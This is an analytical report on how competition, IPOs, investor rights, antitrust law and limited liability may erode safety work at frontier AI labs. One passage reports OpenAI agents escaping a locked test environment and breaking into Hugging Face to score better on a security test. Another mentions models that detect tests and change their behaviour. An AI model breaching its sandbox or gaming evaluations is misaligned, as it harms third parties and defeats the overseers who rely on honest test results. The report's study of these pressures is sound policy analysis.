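# Whether investor and competitive pressure will erode AI safety efforts as labs approach AGI

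## The claim and the companies it concerns

A small number of companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. People in the field call them frontier AI companies, or just labs, and the best known are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Several of them openly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. Some of their leaders also warn that such systems could cause a catastrophe, and the companies pay researchers to make one less likely. People disagree about whether that safety work will hold up as AGI comes closer and more money is at stake. Pessimists expect competitors and investors to make caution too expensive. Some of them think safety has to become part of how the labs do business before they sell shares to the public, or it never will. Anthropic sold shares to the public in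 November 2026.

"Safety work" covers several activities with very different costs. Alignment research tries to make a model pursue what its developers intend, including when nobody is checking. Testing before release looks for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. Safeguards against misuse block or divert harmful requests. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a safeguard that sent sensitive cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, which Anthropic said happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Security work protects the models themselves from theft. Safety work also includes being ready to delay or withhold a model, which costs almost nothing in salaries but possibly a great deal in lost sales. A lab can expand one of these activities while giving up another, so it might hire more alignment researchers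 every year and still become less willing to hold back a product.

An initial public offering (IPO), or listing, is a company's first sale of shares to the public. Before it, founders, staff and a limited group of private investors own the shares. Afterwards, anyone can buy them on an exchange, the price changes throughout the day, and the company reports its results every quarter. In the United States, the company must first file a registration statement, called a Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The main part is the prospectus, which describes the business, its risks and who controls it. A company may submit a draft confidentially, as Anthropic did on 1 June 2026 and OpenAI did a week later. The Next Web pointed out that both did so within two weeks of publishing proposals for an internationally coordinated slowdown of AI development.

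Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose. Willison (2026) traced that purpose through the company's incorporation papers. In 2021, it was to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions changed the quoted phrase to "for the long term benefit of humanity". Neither version specifies how much profit directors should give up. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the duty to balance profit and purpose could lead some investors to discount the stock.

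### Who owns the labs

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. The company priced them at $83 and raised $81.3 billion, breaking the record of $75 billion that SpaceX set in June. The banks that ran the sale then used their option to buy more shares, which took the total to $93.5 billion. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of this, and existing holders who sold shares received the rest (Anthropic, 2026). SpaceX's total, counted the same way, was $85.7 billion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026).

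AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC bought another $26.0 billion of shares in a private placement, a sale to chosen buyers outside the public offering. Most of them sell chips or computing power to the AI industry, and Google belongs to the same corporate group as a rival lab. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day's trading, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

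OpenAI has put off its own listing and remains private. Its controlling owner is a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reported the foundation's interest in the company as of the end of 2025. The other large American labs are part of companies with many other businesses.

| Lab | Owner in December 2026 | Position on the stock market |
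|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Founders, staff, earlier investors and, since November, public shareholders | Listed 19 November 2026; $81.3 billion raised at pricing ($93.5 billion with the banks' option), plus a $26.0 billion private placement |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation (in control), private investors and staff | Private; draft filing made in June 2026 |
| xAI | SpaceX | Inside a company listed in June 2026 |
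| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | Inside a long-listed company |
| Meta's AI division | Meta | Inside a long-listed company |

Stock-market ownership is therefore not new in the industry. The new development in November was a listed company whose only business is AI. At Alphabet or Meta, a delayed model barely shows in the company's results because the advertising business is so large. Anthropic has no comparable business to offset a slow quarter.

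### The twelve-month argument

Michael Dempsey's essay *AI Safety Has 12 Months Left* makes the pessimists' case most sharply. He gave the people who care about safety roughly a year to secure it. Dempsey is managing partner of Compound, a New York investment firm, and does not claim to be a safety researcher. He published the essay in his newsletter and on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI safety. It dates from about early March 2026, because he mentions the previous week's events in a quarrel between Anthropic and the US Department of War. During that quarrel the government labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* dates to 27 February.

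Put as a series of premises, the argument runs as follows.

1. Safety failed to sell. Its advocates had bet that users, regulators and investors would reward cautious labs. Faster labs won the market instead, users rebelled against models that lectured them, and safety teams came to look like a cost, since they slow releases and compete for scarce computing power.
2. Staff are the last constraint. Researchers who care about safety can refuse to build a system, or leave, and this works as long as the lab cannot easily replace them.
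3. Automation will end their leverage. A threat to resign loses its force once AI does a large share of the job. Dempsey expects safety talent to stay scarce for perhaps 12 to 18 months.
4. Listings will hand power to shareholders at about the same time. Dempsey expected both Anthropic and OpenAI to go public within 6 to 18 months. Their valuations depend on growth in products such as autonomous agents, where safety review is slowest and most likely to hold up a launch.
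5. Protections that rest on executives' goodwill, scarce talent or voluntary promises will not last long after that. Safety must therefore become commercially valuable within about twelve months, through the certification of AI systems for business customers, the terms of service contracts, and liability when an autonomous system fails.

The obvious reply to the point about automation is to let AI do the safety research as well. Dempsey gives two answers. The first is that models are getting better at detecting tests and changing their behaviour in response, so people have to stay involved. The second is that companies won't accept the delay. He cites a plan by the safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn under which a lab would use its best models overwhelmingly for alignment and security research and delay release by months. Dempsey calls such plans reasonable but "almost certainly unrealistic",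 because no lab in the middle of a race will use its strongest models that way. This second answer assumes the commercial pressure whose effects the argument is meant to establish, so a reader who doubts that pressure has no reason to accept the answer.

Dempsey's evidence on staff is an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed in support of Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. He regards this as the best case staff could hope for, with a simple moral issue and a clear opponent. The government still penalised Anthropic, and OpenAI got the contract. He doubts that anyone will organise a similar petition about how to test whether a model is deceiving its developers. This is a fair point about the everyday decisions that make up most safety work.

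Dempsey argues by elimination, ruling out customers, company promises, governments and staff, and concludes that only profit is left. The argument depends on that list being complete. In a footnote he allows one exception, Google, where antitrust exposure and the risk to a consumer brand may make safety a matter of corporate survival. There is also some tension between his premise that safety would not sell before and his conclusion that it should sell within a year. He addresses this almost in passing, granting that the business case was "debatable at best" before agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. An agent that goes wrong inside a customer's systems costs the customer money, which an annoying chatbot mostly does not.

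### What readers objected to

Several LessWrong readers were unpersuaded. One complained that Dempsey uses "safety" to mean different things, citing the passage about users who disliked preachy models. The objection is a good one, because a customer who hates lectures may still pay extra for an agent that never deletes the wrong files, and neither preference is much evidence of demand for alignment research. Dempsey, replying as mhdempsey, accepted that safety and alignment are catch-all terms but maintained that the teams responsible affect the product in many ways, from its tone to how much it annoys business customers.

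The same reader found no justification for the twelve-month figure. Dempsey answered that it was "a barometer" based mainly on the approaching listings, and that he thought it quite likely at least one lab would be public within the year. So the figure is a rough guess at when the companies would list. Nobody has measured how long safety measures take to build or how fast they decay.

A more damaging objection, raised by a commenter, is that safety researchers may never have had leverage with investors. If labs fund safety research only to please the star researchers who make the models more powerful, automating safety work would not change the balance of power. That would shift only when AI could replace the stars, and the commenter argued that the problem must already be solved by then. Dempsey's own footnote partly answers this by saying his main point is that AI researchers in general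 care about safety and can quit over it. But on that argument, the date that matters is when AI can replace a lab's most valuable researchers, and his estimate of 12 to 18 months was for safety staff.

Another commenter disagreed that safety researchers are powerless, and suggested they could act outside the labour market by talking to local journalists, advising law firms that are suing AI companies, or publishing forecasts that frighten investors. The commenter later withdrew these suggestions, but they show a gap in the essay, which treats the threat to quit as nearly all that staff can do. Another doubt was that the period Dempsey worries about might not exist, because an AI able to do one of the most complex jobs in the world unaided might leave no time in which human safety research still mattered.

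### Three claims in one

Dempsey conflates three claims that need separate evidence: that commercial pressure on the labs exists, that it reduces safety work, and that the reduction becomes permanent after some date.

Few people dispute that the pressure exists. In NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School said that if a decision made for safety hurts profits, the share price will react and investors will have reason to pressure the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called the rivalry between the labs a "race dynamic" and a bad thing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took the pressure for granted when he promised, on the day of the company's listing, that it would "not bend to either business nor political pressure".

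It is harder to show that the pressure reduces safety work. Amodei maintains that the money from the listing strengthens Anthropic's resolve. He is an interested party, but his argument has some logic, because a company with more cash can better afford to hold a model back for two months, though how much better is unclear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counted $131 billion on hand before the listing, against commitments to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power. Dempsey's chief example of erosion is Anthropic's removal of a provision for a hard pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic did that while it was still private, so the example is evidence of pressure from competitors or private investors, but little evidence of pressure from stock-market shareholders.

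The claim that the loss of safety work would be permanent is the boldest of the three and has the least support. It requires that no later law, accident, customer demand or change of management could restore what a company had dropped. Dempsey offers mainly a general rule, that "markets always win on a long enough time horizon". The labs inside Alphabet and Meta are a problem for any version of the claim that makes listing the decisive event, because they have had public shareholders all along and should already be past the point of no return. A listing also doesn't automatically put shareholders in charge. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as leaving the founders to run the company more or less indefinitely, and trustees with no financial stake can appoint a majority of its board. Dempsey correctly predicted that a lab would go public within the year, as Anthropic did less than nine months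 after he wrote, but his separate forecast about what a listing does to safety could still be wrong.

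## How competition makes caution costly

Competition can weaken safety work even without pressure from the stock market. Suppose two labs each have a model nearly ready, and one plans three months of extra testing. If its rival skips those months, the rival reaches customers first, and the revenue helps pay for the computing power behind its next model. The careful lab can foresee this, so it cuts its testing to two months. The rival has now lost part of its head start, so it trims its own testing further. This race to the bottom doesn't require either lab to be greedy or careless. Both may prefer three months of testing and still end up with almost none, because each controls only its own schedule.

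How much real labs cut back on safety depends on how much speed they gain by doing so and on who bears the harm when something goes wrong. Formal models are useful mainly because building one requires stating assumptions about both.

### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

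A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

The simplest case is the one in which no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, since the AI works with probability *s* either way and enmity measures how much the team cares whose AI it is. The gain from skimping is therefore ε*se*/µ. The cost is ε/*n*, the added risk of disaster times the chance that this team is the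 winner. Gain and cost balance at

*s* = µ/(*en*)

and if that exceeds 1, every team chooses complete safety. More teams or more enmity mean less safety. A larger µ means more, because skill then decides the race and skimping gains little.

If each team knows its own capability but nobody else's, weak teams gamble and strong ones can afford precautions. If everyone knows everything, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. A leader with a thin lead drops nearly all its precautions. The formulas give these chances of disaster:

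| Case | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, µ = 1, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, µ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, µ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The model's comparisons are instructive, though its percentages are not forecasts. Adding teams usually increases the risk. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and µ is large, because a weak, reckless team is then unlikely to win a crowded race. Lower enmity always reduces the risk. Google bought Anthropic shares in November's private placement, so it now gains a little when Anthropic does well, which counts as lower enmity in this model.

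Surprisingly, teams that know nothing about capabilities are the safest in every row, whereas frontier labs know a good deal because they publish their test scores. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) qualifies this result with a later model, in which a lead improves a developer's odds without guaranteeing victory. In that model, revealing rivals' capabilities has two opposing effects. Developers who discover that they are far apart can take more care, while those who discover that they are close cut corners. Races are also usually more dangerous when a small lead does more to decide the winner. Openness about capabilities could therefore make the labs more or less safe, depending on how close they turn out to be. Openness about precautions is different, because a lab that can see its rival testing carefully has less reason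 to fear losing time by doing the same.

In both models, caution slows a team down and never helps it win. That assumption is fairly accurate for delaying a release, but less so where business customers prefer a reliable product.

### Two companies, one prize

In a smaller example, two companies compete for a prize *P*, and a catastrophe would cost each of them *L*. If both are careful or both are hasty, each has a 50% chance of winning, but a hasty company beats a careful one 80% of the time. The risk of catastrophe is 2% if both are careful, 6% if only one is, and 10% if neither is. The table shows each company's expected result in billions of dollars when *P* = 100 and *L* = 200, ignoring the prize lost in a catastrophe.

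| Own choice | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.5*P* − 0.02*L* = 46 | 0.2*P* − 0.06*L* = 8 |
| Hasty | 0.8*P* − 0.06*L* = 68 | 0.5*P* − 0.10*L* = 30 |

Whatever the rival does, switching from care to haste adds 0.3*P* and costs 0.04*L*. Haste pays whenever 0.3*P* exceeds 0.04*L*, that is, whenever *L* is below 7.5*P*. Here it pays easily, so both companies hurry and get 30 each, although both would have had 46 if they had been careful. They have raised the risk of catastrophe from 2% to 10% and gained nothing by it, since each still wins half the time. (Counting the prize lost in a catastrophe lowers the threshold to about 6.6*P*, which changes little.)

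Most people in the industry expect the prize to grow as labs approach AGI. At *P* = $1 trillion, only a loss above $7.5 trillion would make a company careful. *L* need not grow as fast, because shareholders cannot lose more than they invested. Haste may also give a company a larger advantage near AGI. If the first company to automate AI research gains a large lead over the rest, a hasty company might beat a careful one 95% of the time instead of 80%, and the threshold would rise from 7.5*P* to 11.25*P*.

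Companies that compete repeatedly can sometimes avoid this outcome, because each can threaten to stop being careful if the other cheats. With the smaller prize, a company that cheats gains 22 once but loses 16 in every later round, so two later rounds of lost cooperation outweigh the gain. With the trillion-dollar prize and the same *L*, it gains 292, which takes nineteen rounds to outweigh. A company that expects AGI to settle the contest may not believe there will be that many more rounds, or any at all.

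Different numbers in the example would favor caution. If haste near AGI added 8 points of risk instead of 4, the threshold would fall by half. And a chief executive who thinks a catastrophe might kill everyone should set *L* very high and slow down whatever the rival does. Some chief executives do say this could happen, yet their companies still race. One explanation, which the example leaves out, is that they believe the world is safer if their own company wins. If the leaders of two rival companies each believe this about their own company, both companies will hurry, and both leaders will think it responsible.

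### "They could just stop"

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to score better on a security test. A week later, a large number of employees at the leading labs published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It says that AI companies may be close to automating AI research and that progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It also says that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". The employees did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing progress.

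The statement opened with 1,134 signatures, 867 of them named, according to a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). Anthropic employees contributed 533 signatures, OpenAI employees 330, Google employees 191 and Meta employees 62. The total passed 1,200 within a day. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) relayed a rough estimate, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind, and noted that xAI was conspicuously absent.

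Many signatories were very senior. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Dario Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta's AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and two senior executives from Google DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the text, and Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Staff who signed were therefore not defying management, at least at those two companies.

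The signatories agreed on little beyond the text. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in.

*1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, published by The Next Web, quotes a blunt reply from former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky: "It is their company. They could just stop." The signatories answer that stopping alone would let a less careful competitor take the lead. Outside experts quoted in Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, make a similar argument and add that the labs want a neutral body that can check whether a slowdown is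 really happening.

The two-company example partly supports both sides. If one of two hasty companies turns careful, its expected result falls from $30 billion to $8 billion, which is a large sacrifice for a business. But the risk of catastrophe also falls, from 10% to 6%. If a catastrophe would cost the rest of the world $10 trillion, that reduction is worth $400 billion to everyone else, and the company gives up only $22 billion to provide it. Slowing down alone is therefore expensive but not futile, and a company that puts the public first has a reason to do some of it. Sinofsky's reply applies most strongly to the chief executives who signed, and much less to a research engineer, who can quit but cannot stop the company.

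Other critics asked why China would wait if American labs paced themselves. Amodei partly conceded the point in September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that pacing among democracies "will be limited by the lead that U.S. companies have" over authoritarian states. His reasoning closely resembles the 2013 model, in which the leader's precautions depend on the size of its lead.

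A third complaint was that big labs ask for rules in order to keep smaller rivals out. O'Callahan (2026), a Google engineer who signed, answered in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that everyone he knew on the list was sincere. He is probably right about them, but rules can protect incumbents even when the people who ask for them are sincere, so the design of a pacing scheme matters more than its supporters' motives.

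### Why the labs can't simply agree

Binding promises to be careful could get both companies out of the two-company trap, but US antitrust law is an obstacle. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between companies that restrain trade, and an agreement to develop products more slowly closely resembles one. Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. But they treat some kinds as illegal *per se*, without considering any justification, and these normally include agreements between competitors to restrict output.

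*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) applied these rules to four versions of a pause that the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed.

- A lab that pauses on its own, with no agreement behind the decision, runs little legal risk.
- Labs that sign a contract to pause whenever one of their models fails a danger test run a considerable risk, because a court could treat the contract as an output restriction.
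- Labs that each hire the same outside auditor, and promise to pause when the auditor reports a failure anywhere, are in between. They could argue for the rule of reason.
- Labs that pause because a law requires it do not violate antitrust law.

The law is thus strictest about the arrangement that would solve the problem without a government. In its charter, for example, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI first. Felstead points out that stopping alone would be lawful, but that assisting would presumably require the rival's consent, which might make it an illegal agreement.

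Acting for the sake of safety may not protect companies from antitrust law. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work, but the court rejected this defence. An antitrust expert consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, for its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cited the case as a reason to doubt that courts are allowed to weigh safety against lost competition at all.

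On September 3, 2026, sponsors of state AI laws in New York, Illinois and California called on the labs to negotiate a joint pacing framework immediately, with outside verification. They considered coordinated pacing "likely the only" way to prevent a catastrophe (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). On September 12, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), warning that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within nine hours.

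Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called. They allege that the companies unlawfully agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, which would make their subscriptions worth less, and they seek triple damages. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that their evidence is almost entirely public statements. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, which the plaintiffs present as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating. They present Altman's statement that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption as proof of intent. A lab therefore supplies evidence against itself whether it asks for permission to cooperate or goes ahead without asking.

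The plaintiffs may well lose. Three executives praised a rival's essay, but that doesn't necessarily mean they agreed to anything, and Berkowitz noted at the time that it was unclear whether the four labs meant the same thing by "slow". Still, even an unsuccessful lawsuit could make company lawyers nervous about future calls between rivals.

Most of the Chamber's experts still opposed a special exemption for AI. Several preferred guidance from the antitrust agencies, such as a letter stating in advance whether the government would challenge a particular plan. One recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Hanley and Rao (2026) went further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and called the labs' request for an exemption a ruse.

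The sceptics are right that antitrust law leaves the companies plenty of room to be cautious. Any lab may slow down alone, and all of them may lobby for a law that slows everyone, which even the plaintiffs do not oppose. Antitrust law is a real obstacle to a private agreement on the pace of development, but it gives labs little excuse for inaction on most other safety work.

### The race to the top

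Amodei accepts that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom, but he argues that a "race to the top" works against it and that Anthropic exists partly to strengthen this second race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes how it works. Other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Responsible practices attract talented people, so rivals have to match them. Published risk analyses help the public oversee the whole industry.

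Amodei's main example is recruiting. Many people, he writes, join Anthropic because of some responsible practice X, and he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. "Almost without fail", he says, those companies become much more interested in X once a few candidates have done this. The mechanism is plausible, since labs compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. But Amodei doesn't say what X was or which company changed, so outsiders can't check the story, and he has an obvious interest in its being true.

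Amodei also admits that the race to the top works best when the leading company sets the example, but that a safety-minded company that takes the lead speeds up the whole field. In the 2013 model, an extra team usually raises the danger, and Anthropic's founding added one to the race. His claim that the company reduces overall risk therefore holds only if its example does more good than its competing does harm.

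Written safety frameworks spread in an order that fits Amodei's account. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its own framework in May 2024. But governments were also pushing for such documents, and sixteen companies promised to write them at a summit in Seoul that same month. It is hard to say how much of the later spread came from imitation and how much from government pressure.

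AI companies testing each other's models has become slightly more common. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, which Felstead cites as a first of its kind. They tested only models that were already public, so the tests couldn't have delayed a launch.

Outside checks gained support in 2026. In September, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access. On the 29th, the White House announced a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which six companies signed (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* names Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia as participants. Amodei says the accord recommends steps similar to his evaluators. A government was again involved, and the Hugging Face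 break-in would have made outside checks more attractive even if Anthropic had never offered them.

AI labs have mostly endorsed slowing down without committing to it. In September, rival chief executives endorsed an essay on pacing within hours, but this didn't commit any of them to a limit on how fast they develop AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms of the White House accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Labs, even Anthropic, have also weakened their promises to halt development at a danger threshold.

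The two-company example suggests why safety practices are more likely to spread when they barely reduce a company's chance of winning. Suppose a careful company earns an extra reward *R* in recruits, customers and reputation. With the $100 billion prize, full caution is worthwhile only if *R* exceeds $22 billion. A practice that lowers the chance of winning by only one percentage point, such as publishing a framework, needs an *R* of about $1 billion, and good publicity plus a few star researchers might be worth that. With the trillion-dollar prize, the reward for full caution has to exceed $292 billion. Recruiting can supply less and less of that sum if, as Dempsey expects, AI systems take over the recruits' work.

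## How investors' interests bear on safety decisions

A lab's managers decide when to release a model, but other people put up the money, a division this report has so far ignored by treating each lab as a single decision-maker. In May 2026, a judge asked Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, whether anyone could have made AI powerful without substantial capital. According to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*, he replied that it was "the difference between an ant and a cat" and added, "If there is no funding, there is no big computer."

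Sutskever was testifying in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, another co-founder, who accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose and Microsoft of helping it do so. The case produced unusually detailed evidence of how an investor influences a lab. Musk's lawyers chose many of the exhibits, so the evidence may make Microsoft look more powerful than a complete record would.

### How money becomes influence

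A lab that will soon need more money has to look like a good investment, even if no investor asks it for anything. Interconnects' *AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism* overstated this pressure in autumn 2024 when it argued that an independent lab could raise around $100 billion only by "appearing normal to traditional investors". Anthropic took in about $118 billion in November 2026 even though its trustees have power over the board. Investors will apparently accept an unusual structure if the company is growing fast enough.

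Frontier labs still need to raise money. In September, some people suggested that Anthropic might postpone its listing because of public alarm about AI safety. Primack (2026), in *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar*, thought this unlikely, partly because the company "still needs the money" and no frontier lab can stay out of the capital markets. But investors do not always gain from speed. Primack also mentioned a cynical argument that slower development could improve Anthropic's finances by reducing its spending on computing power.

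Some investors also hold contractual rights. Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019 and received no seat on the board. But GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from the Musk case, found that "Major Decisions", including mergers and changes to the company's structure, needed the approval of investors who had contributed most of the money. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so it had a veto. In 2025, OpenAI could not turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation without Microsoft's consent, and a financing led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on that conversion. These rights gave OpenAI good reason to keep Microsoft happy, although they did not allow Microsoft to order the release of a model.

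OpenAI originally capped the profit its investors could take. Such a cap should weaken the pressure for growth, because an investor who has reached it gains nothing from further profit. In 2019, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, doubted that the cap was "terribly constraining", since it was larger than the value of most public companies. In January 2023, Microsoft's president projected a return of $92 billion on $13 billion invested, as GeekWire reported from the trial. The 2025 restructuring removed the caps on Microsoft's returns.

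Conditions on future funding can put more pressure on a lab than voting rights do. Mira Murati, then a senior OpenAI executive, testified that Sam Altman had told her the company needed to meet a revenue goal to keep Microsoft's investments coming. The goal for 2022 was $100 million, and the next investment could be as large as $10 billion. OpenAI expanded its sales effort. A target like this can make a small delay very expensive. If a lab is only just on course to reach $100 million, a safety review that costs it $5 million in sales could put the whole $10 billion at risk.

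In 2026 Amazon announced a larger conditional investment in OpenAI, worth $50 billion, with $15 billion at the start and the rest "when certain conditions are met". Tom's Hardware relayed a report that the conditions might include a stock-market listing or an "AGI milestone". According to filings described by GeekWire, Amazon may buy the remaining shares at any time, but must buy them if OpenAI goes public or one other event occurs. The public version of the filing does not disclose the other event. If it is a level of AI capability, OpenAI has a $35 billion incentive to reach it quickly, at the stage where caution would matter most. As part of the partnership, OpenAI also agreed to use a large amount of Amazon's computing capacity, so Amazon earns money when OpenAI trains and runs more models, in addition to whatever it earns on its shares.

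Public shareholders rarely negotiate terms like these, but they can sell their shares, which can lower the price. A lower price makes it more expensive for the company to raise money and reduces the value of its employees' shares, so managers watch it closely. The share price is a poor measure of whether caution is worthwhile, because investors see the cost of a delay when the company announces it, but nobody sees the catastrophe that the delay prevented. A visible accident can also lower the price, which gives managers some reason to be careful.

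Investors also disagree with one another. In March 2026, while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models, some of its investors pushed for a calmer approach, according to *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (Reuters, 2026). *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the company's most prominent backers had stayed silent in public. *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* (Mathews, 2026) found investors with opposite views of the dispute. Divided owners have trouble forcing a company to act. Anthropic's would have trouble even if they agreed, because the founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, as *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) noted on the day of the listing.

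### Losses that shareholders do not bear

Shareholders have limited liability. If a company causes more damage than it can pay for, its shares may become worthless, but the victims can't claim the shareholders' other assets. This gives shareholders a reason to want less safety than everyone else does.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyzed how people behave when they might cause more harm than they can pay for. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability like one that creates $30,000. Let *x* be the cost of precautions, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident and *h* the harm. Society does best when *x* + *p*(*x*)*h* is as small as possible. A risk-neutral injurer whose assets *y* are smaller than *h* will instead minimize *x* + *p*(*x*)*y*. They will spend too little on precautions, or nothing if *y* is small enough. Shavell's example was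 an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

Suppose that delaying a model would cost a lab $20 billion and cut the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by one percentage point. Society's expected gain is 1% of $10 trillion, or $100 billion, so the delay is worth it. But if the lab is worth $1 trillion, its shareholders can lose only that much in a catastrophe. Their expected gain is $10 billion, so they refuse the delay. They come out ahead only if the lab is worth more than $2 trillion. At $3 trillion, for example, they gain $30 billion and accept the delay.

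Once a catastrophe is large enough to destroy the company, shareholders lose no more if it is larger. Shareholders who would refuse to pay $20 billion to cut the risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe by one percentage point would also refuse if the damage were $100 trillion. At Anthropic's first-day value of about $1.75 trillion, the reduction would be worth $17.5 billion to shareholders, slightly less than it costs, so they would refuse. If the company could survive the catastrophe with half its value, it would have to be worth $4 trillion, rather than $2 trillion, for shareholders to break even.

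The law can reduce this problem. Strict liability makes a company pay for any harm it causes, while a negligence rule makes it pay only if it failed to take proper care. Shavell showed that the negligence rule gives companies a stronger incentive to take care. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 3% without the delay and 2% with it, and that a court would regard the delay as proper care. Under strict liability, the delay reduces the $1 trillion lab's expected liability by $10 billion, as before. Under negligence, the delay removes the lab's liability entirely, which saves it 3% of $1 trillion, or $30 billion, enough to justify the cost of the delay. This works only if courts can tell what proper care is for a new kind of AI. It also fails if the catastrophe would destroy the lab's business regardless of the court's ruling.

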